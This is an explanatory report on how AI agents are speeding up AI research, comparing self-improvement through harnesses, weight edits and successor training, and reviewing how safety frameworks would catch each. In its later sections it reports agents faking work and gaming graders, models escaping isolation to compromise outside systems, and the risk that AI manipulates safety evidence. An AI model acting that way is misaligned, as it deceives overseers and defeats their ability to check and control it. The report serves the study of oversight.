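By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code as a research preview. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Claude probably didn't save the company four years of work, because Anthropic would probably never have paid someone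 to spend that long on the fixes.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each line of code were as good and as concise as before 2025, the eightfold figure would mean that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation uses standard economic assumptions. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. The assumption about quality is also doubtful for at least part of the period, because many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and became about as good only in 2026.

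OpenAI also measures whether agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Code that serves models also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate enormous numbers of attempts.

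The rise from 23 to 46 percent may not measure how much the agents improved, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The figures understate the improvement if researchers delegated harder work as the agents got better, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents do well and did the rest themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The two claims are compatible only if "under human direction" allows for a good deal of help.

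Anthropic reports a higher success rate, 76 percent on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This doesn't show that its agents were better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by how long they would take a person, and a Claude model judges whether each session succeeded.

OpenAI's researchers also use agents far more than they used to. Before June 2026, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report this had reached $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day. These figures show how much researchers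 rely on agents, but a company can spend four times as much on agents without doing four times as much research.

Some of the better evidence that the agents are useful is less direct. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic.

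### Choosing what to do next

High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. Most of their work is writing code, running experiments and fixing problems. A system that trained its own successor would also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude is getting better at this.

Its researchers reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which a person and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the person had taken what turned out to be a detour. Different Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons.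 Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026, about 17 more of the 129.

These were moments when people had chosen badly, so winning 64 percent of the time doesn't show that a model is a better researcher than they are. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The change in win rate from model to model is more informative than any single win rate, because every model was given the same records.

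Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A method that reached 70 percent accuracy would recover half the gap between a floor of 60 percent and a ceiling of 80 percent. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

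The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were better researchers hour for hour. Their method also didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could get a numerical score for each idea.

Open research questions don't come with such a number, which may be one reason the agents working on questions from unpublished papers did not recognize when an approach had failed. In a loop without people, an agent that can't abandon a bad idea could use up an entire computing budget on it.

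### AI that speeds up training

An AI contributes most clearly to its successor when it speeds up training. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. The models then modify the best versions further. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Gemini. This made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent.

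The second figure is much smaller because the kernel takes up only a small part of training time. If a 23 percent speedup saves 1 percent of the total, the kernel took roughly 5 percent of the time, so no speedup could have saved more than that. Still, this is a case of the successor route, since a Gemini model made the next Gemini faster to train. People wrote the harness, chose the kernel as a target and decided to use the result.

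In 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple harness that lets a coding agent experiment on a small language model. Karpathy writes the instructions. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better than before. In a run on Karpathy's nanochat, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 useful ones. Together, the useful changes cut the time needed to train a larger version to a fixed standard by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

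Only about 3 percent of the agent's ideas were useful, but this hardly mattered because each took so little time to test. An agent could not test 700 ideas in full training runs of a frontier model, because each run takes months. It has to test them on small models, and the ideas that work there may not work on large ones, although the nanochat changes did carry over across a modest difference in size. The process was also not recursive, because a better nanochat did not improve the much stronger model that was running the experiments.

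Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was. Differences in the starting code probably explain much of the gap between the three cases. Experts had already spent years tuning Gemini's training code, and Karpathy had tuned nanochat by hand. Halving the training time would take about six independent improvements the size of Karpathy's, or about 69 the size of AlphaEvolve's, and later ones would presumably be harder to find.

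### Whether progress has become faster

Companies care more about the pace of progress than about lines of code, but pace is harder to measure. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

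In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tools made them a median of 3 times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people spend some of the time they save on less important tasks. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

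METR then tried to measure the pace of progress itself. For eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company.

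METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the kind of measure that Cunningham and colleagues used in their economic model. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

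The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside, because someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much less plausible.

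METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it is very uncertain about this share and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50 percent. Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute that researchers use to test their ideas. If agents help researchers to produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more compute to test them, and some of the extra progress comes from that purchase. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

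software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. If compute stayed the same, labour would have to increase about 3.5-fold to double progress.

OpenAI's experience suggests that spare compute rarely stays idle. In August 2026, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. They also ran a record number of experiments per person that month, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a great deal too.

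The distinction between AI's contribution and that of extra compute matters for recursive self-improvement, even if AI led Anthropic to buy the compute by making its researchers more productive. An acceleration that requires the company to keep buying more chips is not self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, and it would slow down if the money or the chips ran out.

A doubled pace could also be a one-off speedup rather than a recursive one. METR's estimate compares two periods, which isn't enough to tell a one-off speedup from the start of a continuing acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition is very uncertain, because METR's own economists had estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

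### What the companies keep private

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of its most important findings for the successor route, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

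That reason is plausible, and METR could state its main conclusions freely. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where experts might disagree.

Anthropic's public report in August 2026 described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. From the private data, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 times.

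Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, meaning that progress has become twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the speedup is plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

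### Harness, model or people

METR separates the effect of AI from other causes, and Tadepalli separates labour from compute, but neither separates the contribution of better harnesses from that of better models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure that does. This is the main gap in the evidence on where self-improvement begins.

Anthropic's record of merged code suggests that better models increased output only once they worked in a harness that could open files and run programs. The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although the company released three generations of Claude in that time. People used these models through a chat window and copied the code into their editors. Output began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when it could work for longer without help.

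However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month as Claude Code, and it may have been the first Claude model good enough to make such a harness worthwhile, since an agent gains little from running its own code if most of that code fails. The increase in 2026 seems to come more from the models, because Anthropic links it to the models' ability to work autonomously for longer, but the harness kept changing too.

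The test of research judgement comes closest to measuring the model alone, because each model reads the same record and suggests one step without tools. Scores rose from 51 to 64 percent, which suggests that newer weights bring better judgement, and judgement is hard to write into a harness. The test of training code compares models on the same problem, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they also used the same harness. Neither company has published anything like the AIDE² experiments, which changed a research agent's harness while keeping its model fixed.

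The human contribution is just as difficult to separate out. When an agent finishes a task in October that it would have failed in March, this may be partly because researchers have learned to describe tasks better or have written better instructions and tools for it. OpenAI's count of interventions includes only the help people give during a task.

Anthropic also describes a harness change that removed some human work. As Claude wrote more code, people could no longer review it fast enough, so the company added an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic looked back at past failures of its website and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. The reviewer is a new check around an existing model, so it belongs to the harness, but it speeds up the work of building the next model. Anthropic hasn't said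 how much time the reviewer saves, or whether Claude or the company's engineers thought of adding it.

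## What the starting point means for risk and oversight

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe fear that AI's abilities will grow faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as a reason to watch automated AI research in particular, because faster progress there could make other threats, such as biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. Whether self-improvement begins with scaffolding or with changes to model weights affects how much warning people would get and who could stop it.

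| | Harness route | Weights route | Successor route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could run it | Anyone who can call a capable model | Anyone with a model's weights and a good GPU | A few companies |
| Time for one round | Hours to days | Hours to days for small edits | Months |
| What trace it leaves | Readable code and instructions | Changed numbers | Code, logs and a huge computing bill |
| How to undo it | Delete the edit | Restore the saved weights | Return to the older model |
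| Where a check fits | Before the agent uses the new harness | Before the new weights replace the old ones | Before and during training, before staff use, and before release |

### How the routes compare

The harness route is open to the most people. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Poetiq used an automated system to build a coding harness with only the access that any paying customer has. The harness raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, from 78.6 to 90.9 percent, and GPT-5.5 reached 93.9 percent with the same harness. The developers of another system, LIFE-HARNESS, evolved a harness around a model with 4 billion weights and found that it also helped 17 other models. Someone could therefore develop a harness on a small, cheap model and then use it with a much stronger one.

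People can read each harness edit, but they may not keep up with all of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed a round about every four hours. One engineer could review changes at that rate, but not the changes of a thousand such agents. Deleting a bad edit also doesn't undo what the agent did while using it. A company that serves a model over the internet could look for self-improvement loops in its customers' requests and close the accounts running them, but nobody can do that once the model's weights are public.

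The weights route requires access to the weights, which leading companies keep private, but it doesn't need much hardware. Fan and colleagues' model edited itself on a single GPU. Comparing the old and new weights shows exactly which numbers changed, but not what the change will do. When Astra edited a small model to improve its mathematics, the model's score for following instructions also rose by 41 points. A harmful side effect could be just as unexpected, and a test would find it only if someone had thought to look for it. Restoring a saved copy undoes every change at once. Removing one bad change while keeping twenty later ones is much harder, especially if ordinary training has spread each of them over many weights.

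The successor route is the easiest to find and interrupt. A frontier training run needs a data centre, a large budget and months of work, so people have many chances to stop it. In 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

Training a new model offers the most room for improvement, since the new model doesn't share the limits of the old one. But Anthropic warns that AI systems used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate how their successors are trained, along with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. Returning to the older model doesn't help if that model did the manipulating. This danger is less serious on the other routes. For example, an agent could leave bad instructions for its later self in a harness, but people can read those.

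So the successor route looks the most dangerous of the three, and the harness route looks the hardest to police. The two routes overlap inside AI companies, where agents do research on the next model. A better harness could speed up that research months before there is a new model to test.

### Whether the rules would notice a new harness

AI companies have written safety frameworks that set out when they will test models for dangerous abilities and how they will respond to the results. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that these frameworks schedule the tests around training. If an agent rewrites its harness between two assessments, the change doesn't trigger a new test.

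This is only partly right for Anthropic. The paper describes a rule from October 2024, under which Anthropic reassessed a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after six months of improvements made since its main training. Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has trained a new model. It publishes an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

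A regular report should eventually cover a new harness. But the conditions for an extra analysis refer to models, and a new harness around a model that Anthropic has already analysed may not meet them. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, an agent could go through 500 to 1,000 rounds of changes between two reports.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, whether the speedup comes from a harness or from new weights. The doubling counts only if further acceleration seems likely. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but Anthropic says it has been hard to put into practice. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model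 had crossed an earlier version, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Since July, steady progress has not counted, even if it would be far slower without AI.

OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model release, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. But as *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* acknowledges, the framework also covers any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including agents that only OpenAI's staff use. A much better harness could therefore lead to an assessment if OpenAI decided that the improvement was large enough. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack skills.

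Some of OpenAI's newer guidance still centres on training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also includes close monitoring of models that staff use internally. Monitoring handles a changing harness better than occasional tests do, because it tracks what the agent does in whatever harness it has at the time. However, it takes a lot of computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

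The criticism fits Google DeepMind best. According to its framework, as quoted in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, the company tests models with "appropriate scaffolding" to estimate what people are likely to build with them, and reassesses them after a round of post-training.

Laws that rely on training compute leave a larger gap. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though regulators can also designate smaller models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Rewriting a harness uses no training compute, so it can't push a model over either threshold.

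Direct weight edits also add almost nothing to the total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 27 billion weights that trained on 30 trillion fragments would have used about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU limit. It could then edit its own weights thousands of times without getting noticeably closer to that limit.

Even for models above the limits, coverage of internal use can be narrow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies both laws, covers its released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around oversight.

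### How much the gap matters

Companies already test models with good harnesses, which leaves some margin for later improvements, but it is hard to know how large that margin should be. Poetiq gained 12 points on a coding benchmark without any special access to the model. OpenAI's framework treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too immature for the margin to be set precisely.

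A frozen model also limits how much a harness can improve the system's abilities, although nobody has measured that limit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that strong models may already be fairly close to it on command-line work, but their agents gained far more from harness changes in unfamiliar games. If dangerous abilities are like command-line work, an overnight harness rewrite seems unlikely to make a safe model dangerous. But they might be more like the games, and these experiments didn't measure them.

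Neither argument is very reassuring about what happens inside AI companies, because models there don't stay frozen for long. A harness only has to make an agent good enough to help train the next model, which may have a higher limit on what it can do.

The gap in the rules is therefore real, but smaller than *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* suggests. The paper's remedy would also be hard to apply. It proposes that auditors track whether a harness is expanding the set of changes an agent can reach. The researchers accept that this would raise false alarms, and they have no principled way to separate ordinary work from an expansion of the harness. For example, a coding agent that writes and runs a test has arguably given itself a new tool. Inspect, the evaluation software published by the UK AI Security Institute, includes an agent that can do this, but the software doesn't record whether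 the set of changes the agent can reach has grown.

A cruder rule might work better. A company could save every version of an agent's harness and repeat its tests for dangerous abilities at fixed intervals, or whenever the agent's scores on ordinary tests jump. It would then not have to decide what counts as a new tool.

### Agents that game their graders

Tests are useful only if the agent can't corrupt the results, and self-improving agents have already done so. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the system sometimes appeared to have done work it had not done. When the researchers asked it to fix this, it often proposed real solutions, but sometimes it gamed the measure of the problem, despite explicit instructions not to. The researchers caught this easily because they had a record of every change. They also ran the system in a sandbox, under human supervision and with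 strict limits on web access.

The Meta-Agent Challenge gave frontier models a day to build a working agent from scratch. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that only five of 39 configurations beat a human engineer's baseline, and that one agent cheated on a task it could not solve honestly. Agents also cheated in PostTrainBench, which asks them to train a language model without help. The essay's most worrying claim is that such cheating becomes more frequent and more subtle as models get stronger. In the AIDE² experiments, reward hacking became less common as the harness improved, but the model stayed the same, so the two findings don't conflict.

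Cheating does more damage in a self-improvement loop than in an ordinary test. The loop keeps whichever version scores best, so a version that cheats can become the basis for later ones. If the score measures safety, the loop may select agents that look safe to the grader, whether or not they are.

Weng therefore wants to keep the verifier, like the permissions, outside the loop that changes the harness. Weng would add held-out tests, audits of the agent's records, and human review of important decisions, but considers it an open question how much of this oversight people can automate. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a similar rule, under which an agent may freely edit its prompts and memory, needs approval to change source code or weights, and may never edit its own judge.

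Keeping evaluation outside the loop is fairly simple on the harness route, and the Self-Harness experiment did so for its grader. It is much harder on the successor route. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, presumably including some of the code that tests new models, so it is unclear what would count as outside the loop. Anthropic expects AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its own risk assessments. It says anyone judging the risk at that point should consider whether AI has manipulated key evidence.

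*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that fixing graders one flaw at a time will eventually fail, because human effort would have to keep up with exponentially growing optimization by AI. This prediction is an extrapolation, and people can also use AI to look for flaws, although they would then have to trust that AI.

Putting the verifier outside the loop also assumes that the agent can't reach it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had not told them to target Hugging Face.

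### Proposals for governing self-improvement

The proposal in the US Congress that bears most directly on self-improvement is a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties.

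A speed limit would suit the problem well because it applies to the result, whether scaffolding or weight changes produced it. But regulators would have to measure capability with the best available harness, or a company could appear to comply while its agents exceeded the limit. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the company would in that time make about three years of progress at the earlier pace.

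Another Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That approval could come too late for the successor route, since a model might spend months helping to build its replacement before its own release.

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" (*Building standards for the next phase of AI*). It has since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

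OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity on a fixed text depends on the weights, so it would miss gains from a better harness. It might also miss much of the effect of a weight edit like Astra's, which mostly stopped a model from repeating itself. The other tests OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would have to cover these cases.

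Shared limits need several companies to agree, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. For this reason, Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry on its own. But it commits to delaying development if necessary when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. An agreement is conceivable for the successor route because it involves so few companies.

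Outsiders are also starting to get a closer look at that route. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public Risk Report is heavily redacted. Such a review would help with a weakness noted in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that the Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

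These measures are aimed at companies that develop frontier models. They would do little about a person who improves a harness around an open model at home, or lets the model edit its own weights. Developers can't recall published weights, so the best time for a check is before release. A developer could give the model a good harness, let it edit a copy of itself, and see how much the copy improves.

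## Tests that would tell the routes apart

Most experiments so far have changed part of an agent and measured its scores on ordinary tasks, which isn't enough to show where recursive self-improvement would begin. Five other tests would be more informative. A university could afford to run some of them, but one needs records that only an AI company has.

### Adding capabilities around a frozen model

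Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a test that they have not run. An agent works on the same tasks, using the same model, with four harnesses that are each more capable than the last. The first gives it no tools, the second lets it run tests, the third also lets it search the code, and the fourth also lets it write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. Unlike in their earlier bug-fixing experiment, the agent completes every round even after it has solved a task.

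The tests would measure the gain per round and the agent's coverage, which is the share of tasks it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug in 10 percent of its attempts. In 50 attempts, it has a 99.5 percent chance of fixing the bug at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A harness that triples the success rate to 30 percent barely changes coverage. But if the success rate rises from zero to 10 percent, the chance of at least one fix in 50 attempts rises from zero to 99.5 percent. Coverage therefore helps show whether an agent is solving new tasks or solving the same ones more often.

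If the harness route leaves much room for improvement, each capability added to the harness should raise the level at which coverage flattens out. With the harness that lets the agent write tools, that level could keep rising during the run. If a harness only draws out what the weights already allow, coverage should be much the same with all four harnesses, which would favour the routes that change the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues would take that result as refuting their hypothesis. They would also abandon it if the gains faded with every harness as gains from human programmers' changes do, because the ordinary process of editing would then explain the results.

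The test would be fairer if it compared harnesses at equal cost rather than at an equal number of attempts, because an agent that writes tools probably uses more tokens per attempt. The scoring also has to work after every round. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues built such a scorer for their earlier experiment, it at first rejected 23 of 50 patches that they knew to be correct. That experiment also had only 55 tasks, and comparing kinds of feedback would have taken roughly 400 to 500.

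*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does part of this work. It adds components to a minimal harness and measures the effect of each on ProgramBench, where an agent writes a whole program from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, file tools raised the score by 4.6 points and subagents designed for the task raised it by 5.9, but compressing the agent's history lowered it by 4.9. All the components together raised the score from 42.9 to 50.3. People wrote these components, and the experiment did not measure gains per round or coverage, so it shows which tools help but not whether they let the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

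Coverage could also rise because the harness has overfit to the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined 21 settings in which a harness search had clearly raised the score on the search tasks. In 14 of them, overfitting and extra computation accounted for more than half of the gain. With the smallest models, the search produced rule-based programs that never called the model. In one set of 35 questions, 21 included the same stock answer, which was correct every time, so a harness could score well just by choosing it. The frozen-model test should therefore measure coverage on tasks the agent has never used to improve its harness.

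### Crossing old and new harnesses with old and new weights

Researchers could compare the two kinds of change directly by improving an agent's harness and its weights separately, with the same budget for each, and then testing all four combinations of original and improved harness with original and improved weights.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 40 | 50 |
| New harness | 52 | 68 |

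The new harness alone adds 12 points, and the new weights alone add 10. If the effects simply added up, the agent with both would score 62. It scores 68, so there is an interaction of

68 − 52 − 50 + 40 = 6

If the harness route is the better place to start, a new harness with the old weights should improve performance more than new weights in the old harness, for the same money. The opposite result would favor changing the model. The test covers the weights route if the new weights come from the model's own edits, and the successor route if they come from a successor that AI trained. A positive interaction means that each change makes the other more valuable, and a negative one suggests that they fix some of the same failures.

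SIA never trained its model in the original harness, so it lacks one of the four combinations. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested all four with two Qwen models on travel planning. A language model first rewrote the harness. The researchers then used LoRA to train each Qwen model on its own best runs in the new harness. The table gives scores out of 1 on 72 held-out tasks.

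| Model size | Neither change | New harness | New weights | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 | −0.044 |
| 9 billion weights | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 | −0.124 |

With the larger model, either change alone did as well as both together. With the smaller model, both together did better than either alone, but the combined gain was less than the sum of the separate gains. Nearly all of these scores are averages of four runs, and Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 between two such averages as noise. The shortfall from the sum of the separate gains is even less certain, because calculating it takes four noisy scores. The smaller model's shortfall could easily be due to chance, but the larger model's is too big for that.

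The negative interaction doesn't show that harnesses and weights are substitutes in general. The models were trained on runs from the new harness, so they had already learned some of what it did. Models trained on runs from the old harness would give a cleaner comparison. The budgets were also very unequal. For the smaller model, testing 26 candidate harnesses took about 5,000 runs, while the training data came from only 384, although collecting those required the finished harness.

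The types of failure are more informative than the totals. The new harness mainly kept the smaller model from getting stuck, and the share of its runs that produced a plan rose from 55 to 90 percent. The larger model already finished almost every plan, but many were poor. Training cut the share of its runs with poor plans from 28 to 5 percent, a reduction the harness search had not achieved. The search may have stalled here because the model proposing changes received no summary of why plans scored badly. Harness search can therefore plateau because of inadequate feedback, even when the frozen model could do better.

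In a second experiment, on web browsing, most of the harness gain came from showing the model its last two pages instead of one. Training on the resulting runs didn't reproduce this gain in the old harness. Tian and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to write what a harness made it write, but still needs the information that the harness supplied.

Other studies compare existing models and harnesses, with conflicting results. *DeltaScience* (2026) found that changing the harness around one model added 11.0 points on scientific problems, while changing the model within a harness added 5.1 to 6.0. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses across many benchmarks. These findings can both be true because they depend on how much the models tested differ from one another, and how much the harnesses do.

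The effects of the harness and the model may not be separable. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts the whole interaction between harness and model as part of the harness's share of the variation in scores. Assigning it to the model would be just as reasonable, so studies should report the interaction separately.

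### Moving a harness to a newer model

An evolved harness might give an agent a lasting advantage, or it might only make up for weaknesses that the next model won't have. To find out, researchers could run the next model in a minimal harness, in the harness evolved for the older model, and in one newly evolved for the next model on the same budget. If harness gains accumulate, the older evolved harness should keep most of its lead over the minimal one. If better models make evolved harnesses unnecessary, as Noam Brown expects, that lead should shrink and a new search should find little to add. If the older harness no longer helps but a new one does, researchers would have to repeat the search for each model.

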